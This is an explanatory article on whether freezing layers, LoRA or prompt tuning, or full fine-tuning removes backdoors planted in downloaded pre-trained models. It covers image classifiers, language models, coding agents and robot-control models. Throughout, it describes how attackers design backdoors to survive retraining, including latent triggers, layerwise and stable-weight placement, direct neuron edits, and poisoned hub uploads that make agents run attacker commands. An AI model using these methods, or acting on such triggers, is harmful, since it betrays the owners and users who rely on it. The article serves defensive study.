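# Freezing or retraining the layers of a pre-trained model that may be compromised

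## Freezing, fine-tuning and what a compromised base model is

Transfer learning means building a machine-learning system on top of a model that someone else has already trained. The *base model* is a file of numbers from a company, a university or a public hub such as Hugging Face, and its new owner adapts it to a narrower task, such as sorting photographs of skin lesions or writing code. The adapted version is the *downstream model*. Many papers call the two "teacher" and "student". People do this mostly because they lack the data or computing power to train an accurate model themselves, as Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) note in their survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*.

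Anyone who reuses a pre-trained model inherits its flaws along with its weights. For each layer, the new owner can either freeze the weights, leaving them unchanged, or train them further.

### Layers, features and the head

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its *weights*, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results on. Training adjusts the weights gradually until the outputs match a set of examples. The intermediate numbers are called *features*. In an image model, early features tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to things such as wheels or eyes. Many features are also useful for tasks the original trainer didn't plan for. The last layer or two, called the *head*, turn the features into an answer.

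The whole model computes h(φ(x)), where x is the input, φ is every layer that helps produce the features, and h is the head. Gao and colleagues split image models the same way, and observe that new owners usually replace the head and then either leave φ unchanged or fine-tune it. A classifier needs a new head for new classes, because a head that picks among dog breeds has no output for "melanoma". People mostly keep a language model's inherited head, because the new task uses the same vocabulary.

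### From a frozen base to a fresh start

Suppose φ has N layers. The options run, roughly, from least change to most:

- Train only the head and freeze all N layers. In the common version, which Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) describe in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, the head is a single linear layer.
- Freeze the first K layers and retrain the rest. K = N is the head-only case again, and K = 0 is full fine-tuning. People freeze from the input end because early features are usually the most general.
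- Freeze the base and add small trainable parts, which goes by the name of parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT). LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, adds to a frozen weight matrix W the product BA of two thin matrices, and trains only B and A. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a thin side of 8, that means 65,536 trainable numbers beside 16.8 million frozen ones. Prompt tuning is smaller still: it trains a handful of vectors that the model receives ahead of every input.
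- Fine-tune everything, so that every inherited weight may change.
- Train from scratch, from random weights, and inherit nothing except perhaps the design of the network.

LoRA is hard to classify as either freezing or retraining. It keeps the inherited weights W fixed, but an adapted layer computes (W + BA)x instead of Wx, so the features can change at every depth. Training only the head leaves both the inherited weights and the features unchanged. "The base is frozen" can therefore mean that only the weights are fixed or that the features are fixed too, and it is worth checking which meaning applies in a given paper.

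What freezing does is easiest to see in a single step of gradient descent, the standard training procedure. Let w be the weights of the head, θ the weights of φ, L the loss (a measure of how wrong the output is) and η a small step size. One step is

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

θ ← θ − η · m · ∂L/∂θ

with m = 1 for a weight the owner retrains and m = 0 for a frozen one. When m = 0 the second line reads θ ← θ, and it reads the same after a million steps.

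For example, a toy model with one weight in each part has φ(x) = θx and h(z) = wz, with θ = 2 and w = 0.5. For a training example x = 1 whose correct output is 3, the model outputs 1. With squared-error loss ½(output − 3)², the gradients are −4 for w and −1 for θ, so a step of size 0.1 moves w to 0.9. If θ is trainable, it moves to 2.1 and the new output is 1.89. If θ is frozen, it stays at 2 and the new output is 1.8. Both outputs are closer to 3, but only training θ changes the weight that came from the previous owner.

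If x = 0, both gradients are zero and neither weight changes, whether or not it is frozen. This is why the definition of full fine-tuning says every inherited weight *may* change. If a weight doesn't affect the loss on the new owner's data, its gradient on that data is zero, and a hidden fault that doesn't show on ordinary inputs may well depend on such weights.

### Four faults that a base can carry

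"Compromised" covers several different problems, and retraining does not act on them all in the same way.

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) likens it to a learned instruction to do a particular thing if a certain phrase appears. The standard example for image models, also used by Gao and colleagues, is a driving system that reads stop signs correctly but reads one with a post-it note on it as a speed limit of 80. In a latent backdoor, the attacker plants only part of the association between trigger and behaviour, and the new owner's training completes it.

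Public weights are a weakness even when nobody has tampered with them. Most transfer learning starts from a few standard public models, as Goldblum and colleagues point out, so an outsider can study the same φ that the new owner has frozen and look for inputs that cause errors. These are usually *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly so that an untampered model gets them wrong. An attacker can choose any backdoor trigger, and it typically works on any input, whereas an adversarial example has to exploit the model's existing weak points, and the attacker usually has to craft a new one for each input.

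A model can also memorise traces of individual training records. Someone who queries it may be able to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training set (*membership inference*) or even recover some of the text. This puts the people whose data trained the base at risk, and they may have no connection to the new owner.

The last fault is a data trap. An attacker can tamper with a base model so that further training writes the next owner's records into the weights in a recoverable form. The trap does nothing until somebody retrains the model.

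### What the new owner cannot see

Someone who downloads a checkpoint (the saved file of weights) can learn very little about any of this from the file. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, notes that users have limited knowledge of a checkpoint's training data, that nobody can read weights the way they read source code, and that there is no established procedure for certifying a download as clean.

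Ordinary testing does not help much either. The owner does not know the trigger, so the test set does not contain it, and the backdoored model scores like a clean one. The test machine can also matter. *Weight2Shell* (2026), from the security company CertiK, showed that identical weights could lie dormant on an NVIDIA graphics processor but run a shell command on Apple hardware, because the two chips round numbers slightly differently.

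The owner also does not know how deep the fault lies, and freezing the first K layers assumes that it lies in later ones. Gao and colleagues describe one attack that alters the feature extractor and another that retrains only the part of the network between some chosen internal neurons and the output. Lazarus, the method Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) present in *Lazare, veni foras*, edits a few rarely active neurons in the final block before the output. In a poisoned pre-training run, every weight is being trained and no one chooses which layer to alter. An owner who freezes the early layers and retrains the late ones would at least be training the block that Lazarus edits, but would leave an attack on the early feature layers in place.

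### How researchers measure the damage

Two percentages describe a backdoored classifier. *Clean accuracy* is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. *Attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs for which it gives the output the attacker wanted. Suppose a model labels 940 of 1,000 clean images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 94%. A tester then adds the trigger to 900 images from outside the attacker's target class, and the model assigns 855 of them to that class, so its ASR is 95%. If fine-tuning on clean data reduces the 855 to 171, ASR falls to 19%, a fifth of its original value. A low ASR means little without the clean accuracy, because a model that outputs nonsense can also have a low ASR.

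For agents, which are language models connected to software that executes their commands, the definition of success needs to be slightly more specific. Syros and colleagues count an attack as successful only when the model emits the attacker's command in a form that the software accepts. They also report a false-trigger rate, which is how often the command appears without the trigger. This rate matters because people would soon notice a backdoor that often misfires.

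Detectors and membership-inference attacks need a different measure, because they sort cases into suspicious and innocent and can err both ways. The *true-positive rate* is the share of bad cases they flag, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of innocent cases they flag by mistake. Flagging everything gives a true-positive rate of 100%, so the informative figure is the true-positive rate *at a fixed false-positive rate*. For example, a detector might give suspicion scores to 1,000 clean models and 100 backdoored ones. If the threshold is set so that exactly 10 clean models score above it, the false-positive rate is 1%. If 40 backdoored models also score above it, the detector has a true-positive rate of 40% at a 1% false-positive rate.

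Even a small false-positive rate matters because most models are presumably clean. Zeng and colleagues report a detector that flags 91.4% of edited checkpoints at a false-positive rate of 9.7%, without needing a clean copy for comparison. If 10 of 1,000 downloaded models carried the edit, the detector would flag about 9 of them and about 96 clean models, so roughly eleven of every twelve alarms would be false. It would still be useful for deciding which models to inspect more closely.

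### How a poisoned checkpoint reaches a user

Attackers have already put malicious models on public hubs. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) reports scanning all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and finding five malicious ones, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. Two hid a remote-access trojan, a program that gives an outsider control of the machine, and the other three steered coding agents into downloading and running a script. All five were still online on 27 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

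Despite what the headline suggests, those numbers count downloads, not infections, and some of the copies came from before the attacker had armed the trojan. The malicious content was in bytes appended to the file and in the chat template, a small script that formats each prompt. None of it was in the trained weights, so neither freezing nor retraining them would have removed it.

Recent evidence on backdoors in model weights comes from laboratories and covers several points of entry, the earliest being the public web. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on text of which 0.1% was poisoned, then used only clean data to train each one further as a command-line agent. The largest ran the attacker's command on roughly 92% of inputs containing the trigger. Some effect survived even at a poison rate of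 0.0005%. These models are small by current standards, but the attack succeeded more often as model size increased, which is evidence against scale diluting the problem. An honest publisher could release such a base model without knowing it was compromised.

Someone can also take a clean open model, fine-tune a backdoor into it and publish the result as an improvement. Syros and colleagues did this in the laboratory with two open-weight models and three agent programs, and reached a success rate of 96.2% in the best of many configurations. I find it at least as troubling that some poisoned models beat the clean baseline on standard benchmarks, because a user who chooses by benchmark score has a reason to prefer them. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft publication that shares three authors with the Syros paper, warns that poisoned datasets, as well as poisoned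 checkpoints, can lead an agent to run an attacker's code.

Someone with write access to the stored file can plant a backdoor without a training run. Zeng and colleagues changed seven neurons in an 8-billion-parameter model, which then produced the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of test cases with the trigger and in none of the benign ones. The method was less reliable on a 27-billion-parameter model, where an edit that took comparably little effort worked 51% of the time, or 83.7% with more example data. An attacker could get write access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, as Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, so models that a company trained itself are exposed too.

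Users often run a compressed copy, a fine-tune or a merge of several models that a third party uploaded, and each person involved had a chance to alter it. LoRA adapters circulate separately from the base model, so an owner can freeze a clean base and still import a backdoor with the adapter. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage check for backdoored adapters before deployment. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) identifies software packages and shared prompt templates as further routes.

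Zeng and colleagues recount that in 2023 the company Mithril Security edited an open language model to state a single targeted falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face, and that the model kept its normal scores on standard benchmarks. This proof of concept showed that attackers could distribute a compromised model this way. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft has not observed attackers using the Lazarus technique. This is mildly reassuring, but victims of a backdoor that passes ordinary tests have little reason to report anything until the trigger appears.

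## How a backdoor in frozen layers reaches the new model

The owner of a new image classifier almost always discards the pre-trained model's head. This removes the backdoor only if the attacker linked the trigger to an output of that head. If the trigger instead changes the features, and the owner freezes the layers that compute them, the new model inherits the backdoor intact.

### Why replacing the head removes nothing

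Let x\* be a genuine example of the class the attacker is aiming for, say a photograph of a particular employee, and let x′ be a photograph of somebody else with the trigger added. Suppose the attacker has altered φ, the frozen part of the model, so that

φ(x′) = φ(x\*)

Then, for every possible head h,

h(φ(x′)) = h(φ(x\*))

because a function gives equal outputs for equal inputs. It makes no difference whether h is one linear layer or a deep network, or how much clean data the owner trains it on. Any head that identifies the employee correctly also gives the employee's name to the stranger with the trigger. A more accurate head actually makes the attack more reliable.

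Even an owner who discovered the trigger could not fix the backdoor by training only the head. The owner could add triggered photographs of the strangers to the training set with their correct labels, but the head would then receive identical features under different labels, so it could not classify both the strangers and the employee correctly.

The same reasoning applies when the owner retrains several late layers, because h can stand for everything after the frozen part. *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2020) states that if the features at layer K precisely match the target's, the model misclassifies the input whatever the later weights are.

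Real attacks produce a close match rather than an exact one, so the size of the remaining difference matters. A linear head scores each class c as w_c · φ(x) + b_c, where w_c and b_c are the weights and the constant for that class. If φ(x′) and φ(x\*) are a distance ε apart, the target's lead over class c can differ between the two inputs by at most ‖w_target − w_c‖ · ε. For example, suppose the target leads class c by 4 points on the genuine photograph, the weight vectors differ by 10 and ε is 0.1. The lead changes by at most 1, so the target still leads by at least 3 on the triggered photograph.

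A head with very large weights in the right direction could separate the two inputs. But clean training includes no triggered inputs, so it provides no training signal for learning that direction.

The argument holds only if the new task includes the target class. Otherwise there are no genuine examples for the triggered input to resemble, and the model may give it almost any label.

### A backdoor for a class the base does not have

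Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, turned this into a working attack on base models. In their illustration, an attacker prepares a face-recognition model so that a certain tattoo produces the same features as Elon Musk's face. The model has no output for Musk until Tesla downloads it, adds him as a class and trains on clean photographs of him. That training connects his features to his name, so the system now identifies anyone with the tattoo as Musk. Tesla has thus completed the latent backdoor described in the previous section.

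The attacker trains the base model to classify accurately and to produce similar features for triggered inputs and inputs from the target class. The attacker then restores the original output layer, which removes the target from the list of classes, so someone who tests the base label by label won't find the backdoor. The trigger in these experiments was a square patch covering 4% of the image, with a pattern computed for the target. Random patterns worked less than 20% of the time on traffic signs.

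Yao and colleagues tested the attack on four tasks. They used at most 50 images of the target, and the downstream owner froze all but the last layer or two. The attack succeeded 96.6% of the time on handwritten digits and 100% of the time on traffic signs, faces and irises. With a single image of the target, it succeeded 92.4% of the time on faces but only 46.6% on digits, where the model was much smaller.

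They describe the clean accuracy of the infected models as comparable to that of clean ones. This is fair for three of the tasks but overstated for faces, where the infected models reached 91.8% and the clean ones 97.4%. An owner would notice a gap of that size if they had a clean version of the same base model to compare against, but most owners have only the version they downloaded.

The attack also worked when the attacker's images came from a different source than the owner's. Phone photographs of American stop signs gave 100% success against a classifier that the owner trained on a standard road-sign collection. Five images cropped from headshots found online gave 90.8% against an iris scanner. An attacker can also plant several targets in one base model, in case any of them later becomes worth impersonating. When Yao and colleagues tested this with politicians' faces, success stayed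 near 100% for up to three targets and was still 60% with nine.

The attack depends on guessing which layers the owner will freeze. This is easier than it sounds because publishers of base models commonly recommend how many to freeze. Yao and colleagues cite tutorials from Google and Facebook that advised training only the last layer. A malicious publisher can recommend freezing at least as far as the backdoor, so an owner who doubts a checkpoint also has reason to doubt its publisher's advice on freezing.

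### How far back the owner has to retrain

In the paper's most useful experiment, Yao and colleagues varied only the number of frozen layers, from 0 to 15, and trained every downstream model on the same photographs. The face model had 16 layers, and the backdoor was at the 14th, meaning that layers 1 to 14 together produced the match between triggered and genuine features.

The attack succeeded 100% of the time when the first 14 or 15 layers were frozen, and 0% of the time when any layer before the 14th was retrained.

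The drop is abrupt, presumably because the match is easily broken. Retraining an earlier layer shifts the features of both ordinary and triggered faces, and the retraining data contains no triggered examples to keep the two matched. But the 0% applies to an attack that relied on those layers staying fixed, and other attackers have designed backdoors to survive full fine-tuning.

Clean accuracy also fell as the owner trained more layers. Yao and colleagues attributed this to overfitting. The downstream set had about 6,000 photographs of 65 people, and a large network can fit so few examples without learning much that applies to new ones. Training more layers therefore removed the backdoor but also lost some of the benefit of starting from a base model.

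If a backdoor has depth d, freezing the first K layers preserves it whenever K is at least d. To keep the accuracy and lose the backdoor, the owner must freeze enough layers to maintain accuracy but fewer than d, and ordinary tests give no information about d. Retraining every layer (K = 0) is the only choice that reaches the backdoor at every possible depth, but it also requires the most data from the owner.

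Yao and colleagues found that their attack worked well from layer 3 of 4 in the digit model, layer 6 of 8 in the traffic-sign model and layer 14 of 16 in the face and iris models. Success was much lower at earlier layers, where the features run to tens of thousands of numbers and the attack's optimisation often failed to find a match. They suggest that an owner could run the attack on a private copy of the base model, find the earliest layer at which it succeeds and use that to decide which layers to retrain.

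This is sensible, but it measures only the owner's ability to attack the model. Suppose the owner's attempts fail at every layer before layer 14, and the owner freezes only the first 12 layers to leave a margin. If an attacker with more data and computing power managed a match at layer 10, the backdoor would survive intact because that layer is frozen. Yao and colleagues concede that a strong enough attacker could force the owner to retrain every layer.

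### Pruning, blurring and searching for the trigger

Since full retraining is expensive, Yao and colleagues also tested three cheaper defences on the face model. None was practical.

Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a small change that sends every input to the same label, assuming that such a change exists only for a backdoored label. It cannot check the base model, which lacks the target label. On the downstream model, it produced a pattern quite unlike the real trigger. Yao and colleagues suspect the search fails because it runs from the pixels to the final label, while the tampering ends at an internal layer.

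Fine-Pruning removes the neurons that contribute least on clean inputs, then fine-tunes the rest to restore accuracy. Attack success began to fall only after it had removed a quarter of the neurons, and by the end clean accuracy was below 11.5%. Blurring each input worked somewhat better, because the trigger depends on a precise pattern, but reducing attack success below 20% also reduced clean accuracy to below 65%.

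Wang and colleagues designed a backdoor to survive both pruning and retraining on clean data. Clean retraining does not change the weights of neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, but pruning removes those neurons. Wang and colleagues therefore built the backdoor on neurons that were active enough to escape pruning and that changed little in clean retraining. On a face model, pruning reduced the attack's success rate from 95.4% to about zero only after removing more than 86% of the neurons, when clean accuracy was under 20%. Against a plainer version of the attack, pruning cut the success rate to 10% with a 5% loss of accuracy.

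Pruning can work well against an attacker who did not expect it. Similarly, a filter that reconstructs each input to expose unusual ones cut the attack's success rate on faces from 95.4% to zero, until Wang and colleagues designed the trigger to get past the filter.

The researchers ran similar attacks on classifiers for brain scans and heart traces, trying to make abnormal records pass as normal. The attacks succeeded 91% to 95% of the time on data from the original collections. The brain-scan collection had only 253 images before the researchers generated altered copies, and the model's accuracy on clean data was about 76%, so a hospital would be unlikely to rely on it. But small collections are common in medicine, and their owners have an unusually strong reason to freeze most of the base model.

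### LoRA and prompt tuning leave the backdoor in place

Owners of language models more often choose between full fine-tuning and PEFT. The argument about heads is not conclusive for LoRA, because LoRA can change the features. An adapter could in principle separate φ(x′) from φ(x\*), but whether this happens in practice is an empirical question.

Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, planted backdoors in all the weights of three language models, then adapted the models with clean data to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Two of the models, BERT and RoBERTa, are small and analyse text, while the third, LLaMA, is larger and generates text. The trigger was a rare word ("mn"), a fixed sentence about watching a 3D film, or a particular sentence structure. In the first set of experiments, the attacker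 knew the task but not the owner's data, and used a different collection of reviews. The table gives attack success rates after the owner's clean training.

| Base model and trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, rare word | 77.63% | 99.70% | 98.78% |
| BERT, fixed sentence | 68.24% | 100% | 99.78% |
| BERT, sentence structure | 67.88% | 79.32% | 91.32% |
| RoBERTa, rare word | 13.75% | 99.74% | 100% |
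| RoBERTa, fixed sentence | 9.35% | 87.09% | 97.76% |
| RoBERTa, sentence structure | 58.45% | 71.10% | 80.60% |
| LLaMA, rare word | 33.66% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMA, fixed sentence | 14.19% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMA, sentence structure | 47.19% | 70.85% | 95.05% |

LoRA preserved more of the backdoor than full fine-tuning in all nine rows. On average, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time after LoRA and 43% after full fine-tuning. The difference ranged from 11 percentage points for BERT with the sentence-structure trigger to 86 for RoBERTa with the rare word. LLaMA's result alone (100% after LoRA, 14.19% after full fine-tuning) would overstate how well full fine-tuning removes the backdoor. For BERT with the rare word, the attack still worked on more than three quarters of triggered reviews after full fine-tuning.

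Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the small number of weights that PEFT trains. Their explanation is supported by results on RoBERTa, where average attack success was 90.43% with P-tuning v1 and 58.83% with P-tuning v2, which trains more weights. The absence of triggers from the fine-tuning data probably matters too. If the inherited features already sort reviews well, an adapter trained for that task needs to change little, so the link between trigger and label is likely to survive.

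In a second set of experiments, the attacker had the owner's training data. LLaMA with the fixed-sentence trigger then kept an attack success rate of 99.67% after *full* fine-tuning, compared with 14.19% in the first set. Zhao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning overwrites less of the backdoor when the new data resemble the data used for poisoning. A plausible explanation is that the model already fits those data, so the loss is small and the weights change little. An attacker could realistically have the owner's data, because many owners train on the same public datasets.

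### Using the backdoor's confidence to catch it

Because a backdoor persists under PEFT, it is also easier to detect in use. Earlier researchers had found that backdoored models assign the attacker's label with nearly 100% confidence, and Zhao and colleagues based a detector on this finding.

The owner makes a second copy of the suspect model and trains it, with PEFT, on clean reviews with random labels. Because the labels are unrelated to the reviews, the copy ends up about 50% confident in either answer on an ordinary review. The training has little effect on the link between trigger and label, so a triggered review still produces high confidence. Once the system is in use, every input goes through the copy first. If the copy's confidence exceeds a threshold, which Zhao and colleagues set at 70%, the system rejects the input. Otherwise, the system passes the input to the working model.

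For LLaMA with LoRA, the detector reduced attack success from 100% to zero for both the rare word and the fixed sentence, and lowered clean accuracy by one or two points. Another method, which deletes words that look out of place, left attack success at 21.45% for the rare word and 93.83% for the sentence. This difference is roughly what one would expect, because a fluent sentence contains no odd word to delete.

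The detector was less effective when the trigger was a sentence structure, which ordinary reviews can share. Attack success on LLaMA with LoRA fell from 70.85% to 29.04%, and when the attacker had the owner's data, it fell from 98.57% only to 55.34%. For BERT with the fixed-sentence trigger, attack success was still 17.82% with the detector, and accuracy dropped by about six points. An attacker who expected the check could presumably aim for a less confident backdoor, though it would be less reliable. The method also needs a task with a short list of labels, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent of 50% confidence would be for an agent that writes commands.

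Where the detector applies, an owner can keep the base frozen and refuse suspicious inputs. But the backdoor stays in the working model, so anyone who later uses that model without the detector is exposed again.

### Trainable weights that barely move

A trainable weight can stay almost as fixed as a frozen one. Under plain gradient descent, a weight's total change is at most the step size times the sum of its gradients' magnitudes, so a weight with small gradients stays near its inherited value. If an attacker can predict which weights will have small gradients, those weights are a good place for a backdoor.

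In language models, a backdoor in the early layers can survive fine-tuning. Li, Song and colleagues (2021) observed in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* that fine-tuning BERT mainly changes its later layers. Earlier attacks trained the backdoor through the model's final output, which put most of the tampering there too. Li and colleagues instead trained every layer to respond to the trigger.

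After full fine-tuning on short film reviews, Li and colleagues' backdoor changed the label of 56.5% of triggered reviews, against 12.0% and 18.0% for two earlier methods. A clean model mislabelled 8.9% in the same direction, so the earlier backdoors had nearly gone. RoBERTa's 9.35% in the table above is similar to the clean model's rate, so it probably reflects almost no backdoor effect. Li and colleagues' layer-by-layer analysis showed that the early layers of the fine-tuned model still reacted to the trigger, and that the reaction faded only in the top few.

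The new method's advantage was small or absent on some tests. On IMDB film reviews, which averaged 230 words instead of 10, the same poisoned model reached just 15.0%, hardly more than the 11.0% and 11.5% of the earlier methods. A single trigger word seems to have little effect in such long reviews. With ten triggers in each review, the figure rose to 55.7%. On one of the spam-filtering tests, the older methods survived as well as the new one, at 82.1% and 85.2% against 81.2%.

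Li and colleagues fine-tuned on the film reviews at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, which is higher than the usual range for BERT of 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵. At the bottom of that range, all the backdoors remained effective, including the older ones. The effectiveness of the older ones fell below 50% at about 7 × 10⁻⁵, while the layerwise backdoor lasted until the rate was so high that the model could no longer learn the task properly. Whether retraining every layer removes a backdoor therefore depends on the learning rate. The layerwise backdoor is most durable in the layers nearest the input, so the usual practice of freezing from that end preserves it where it is hardest to remove.

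Fine-tuning also changes some parts of robot-control models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements, much more than others. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, fine-tuned one such model on several sets of tasks and measured the change in each part. The image-processing and language parts changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the part that outputs movements and the part that takes in the robot's joint positions. Their attack, INFUSE, puts the backdoor only in the parts that change little. The trigger is an everyday object in the scene, such as a blue mug.

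Zhou and colleagues provide the best evidence that placement matters, because they varied only which parts of the model carried the backdoor. After the user's fine-tuning on clean data, average attack success over four sets of simulated tasks was 95.3% with the backdoor in the stable parts, 42.2% with it spread over the whole model, and 10.8% with it in the fast-moving parts.

"Success" has an unusual meaning here. The formula is

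ASR = (1 − s′/c′) × (s/c), with a maximum of 1

where s′ and s are the attacked model's rates of completing its task with and without the trigger, and c′ and c are the same rates for a clean model. In one set of tasks the attacked robot succeeded 2.0% of the time with the mug present and 95.6% without it, while the clean model managed 96.2% and 96.9%. This gives (1 − 0.021) × 0.987, or 96.6%. The attacker has made the robot fail, which is easier than making it do something in particular.

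The formula also counts a general drop in performance as attack success. With the backdoor in the fast-moving parts, the robot completed one set of tasks 77.5% of the time with the trigger and 76.0% without it. The trigger evidently had no effect, but the formula still gives an attack success rate of 15.3% because both completion rates were well below the clean model's. The true difference in attack success between the stable and fast-moving parts is therefore probably larger than the figures of 95.3% and 10.8% suggest.

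INFUSE also worked on two other robot-control models, with attack success of 85.9% and 91.7%, and on a physical robot arm, with 79.8%. The attacked model often failed on the arm even without the trigger, succeeding only 28.3% of the time on average over three tabletop tasks, compared with about 5% with the trigger. Attack success was still 87.5% in simulation after heavy compression of the camera images, and 90.4% after resetting up to a fifth of the model's modules.

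An owner can compare the weights before and after fine-tuning to see which parts have hardly changed. Zhou and colleagues propose looking for unusually static modules. But these modules are static in clean models too, so the comparison can show where a backdoor could have survived, but not that one is there.

BadEngram, a backdoor in open-weight language models, may be a newer example. In October 2026, The Datatech Times published the security company Pillar Security's announcement of it (*Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs*). Whether BadEngram belongs with these attacks depends on which weights hold the backdoor and how much an owner's fine-tuning changes them.

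## What full fine-tuning erases and what survives it

Full fine-tuning can change every inherited weight, but the owner trains on clean data, so the loss never includes a triggered input. Even so, the previous section's comparison with PEFT showed that full fine-tuning nearly erases some backdoors, though it leaves others largely working.

Clean training can damage a backdoor because the backdoor and the ordinary task share many weights. When training adjusts a shared weight to suit the new task, the response to the trigger changes too, and the clean data has no triggered examples to restore it. This is an instance of *catastrophic forgetting*, the tendency of a network trained only on new material to lose older skills. How quickly the backdoor fades depends on how the weight changes that help the new task affect the response to the trigger.

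### What one clean step does to a backdoor

Let L_cl be the loss on the owner's clean data. Let the backdoor loss, L_bd, be the average of −log p over triggered inputs, where p is the probability that the model gives the attacker's output. For a strong backdoor, L_bd is near zero. The owner cannot compute L_bd without knowing the trigger, but training on clean data can still change it.

Write G_cl and G_bd for the gradients of the two losses with respect to the weights. As before, m is 1 for a trainable weight and 0 for a frozen one. A clean training step moves weight i by −η · mᵢ · G_cl,i. For a small step, the change in any loss is roughly its gradient times the movement, summed over all the weights, so

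change in L_bd ≈ −η · Σᵢ mᵢ · G_bd,i · G_cl,i

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) derive this rule in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* for the case where every weight is trainable. The sum is the inner product of the clean-task and backdoor gradients over the trainable weights, which equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Clean training raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor when the cosine is negative, and strengthens the backdoor when it is positive.

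If the owner freezes every weight that affects the backdoor loss, each term in the sum is zero and the backdoor doesn't change. If the owner trains a new head on a frozen base, the backdoor can still change through the head. In the latent backdoor, triggered inputs have nearly the same features as genuine examples of the target class, so the head's gradient is nearly the same on both, and training on the genuine examples strengthens the backdoor.

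Suppose both gradients have length 1, the step size is 0.01 and the cosine is −0.2. Each step then adds 0.002 to the backdoor loss. If the loss starts at 0.10 and the gradients stay constant, it reaches 1.10 after 500 steps. The probability of the attacker's output is e^(−loss), so it falls from about 0.90 to 0.33.

A classifier with two labels would stop giving the attacker's label at about step 297, when that label's probability drops below one half. So the attack success rate can stay near 100% for hundreds of steps while the backdoor weakens, and then fall suddenly. If the cosine were +0.2, each step would instead reduce the loss by 0.002 until it was close to zero.

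Real gradients change during fine-tuning. When a model chooses among outputs by probability, the gradient of −log p with respect to the score of the attacker's output has size 1 − p, which is about 0.10 at the start of the example and 0.67 at the end. A well-learned backdoor therefore tends to erode slowly at first and faster later, so an attacker has reason to make it as strong as possible before release.

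The rule also leaves out curvature. When the backdoor loss is at its minimum, G_bd is zero and the rule predicts no change, but a step in almost any direction still raises the loss a little. The rise is larger where the loss curves more sharply around the minimum.

### Ordinary backdoors fade under repeated updates

*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (Li, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2023) covers models whose owners keep updating them. The researchers, a different group from the one behind the layerwise attack, trained small image classifiers on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and poisoned 10% of the first training set. They then fine-tuned each model 15 times on clean images that changed slightly with each update. For example, they rotated the digits another 4° each time. Without updates, accuracy on the digits would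 have fallen from 99% to 46%, so an owner would have good reason to keep training.

The group tried three kinds of trigger: a small patch, a faint overlay and a subtle warping of the image. All three lost their effect as the model was updated, while clean accuracy held steady. They faded faster when the data drifted more, as one would expect if larger changes in the data force larger changes in the weights. More visible triggers lasted longer, and the warping, the hardest to see, faded soonest.

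Li and colleagues also proved that enough clean training removes a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The clean data determine where that point is. Poisoning changes only where fine-tuning starts, so enough training on clean data brings the model as close to the clean solution as the owner likes. In the proof, a larger share of poisoned data means that fine-tuning needs more steps. But in the experiments, a larger share made the backdoor last longer only up to a point, and at high shares it disappeared almost at once. Neural networks don't have bowl-shaped losses, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

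With a learning rate of 0.5 instead of 0.005, none of the backdoors lasted beyond the first update, but after 15 updates accuracy had dropped from 99% to 91% on digits and from 92% to 60% on photographs. When the rate instead rose to 0.5 and then fell to zero within each update, the backdoor was gone after one update in most cases, and accuracy stayed at 99% on digits and 91% on photographs.

The researchers counted a backdoor as surviving only while it worked on more than half of triggered inputs, so one that still worked 40% of the time would count as ended. A partly erased backdoor may also be harder to find. Neural Cleanse, the trigger-search method from the previous section, looks for a trigger that works nearly every time. When Li and colleagues relaxed it to accept triggers that worked half the time, clean models scored 2.27 on average, above the cutoff of 2 that the method uses to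 flag a backdoor.

None of these attackers designed their backdoors to survive fine-tuning. Most of the remaining evidence comes from researchers who did, or who tested much larger models.

### Low points that still contain the backdoor

A network's loss has many low points, some with a backdoor and some without, and a model can do the ordinary task well at either kind. Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024), in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, demonstrated this by testing models along the straight line from the weights of a backdoored model to those of its fine-tuned version. With an ordinary backdoor, clean accuracy barely changed along the line while attack success fell almost to zero, which showed that fine-tuning had moved the model out of the region where the backdoor worked.

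They then built backdoors that are harder to erase by fine-tuning. The attacker first trains the backdoor in a flat region of the loss landscape, where moderate changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. Before release, the attacker simulates the owner's fine-tuning by training the model on clean data at a low learning rate, with a penalty for changing weights that matter to what it learned earlier.

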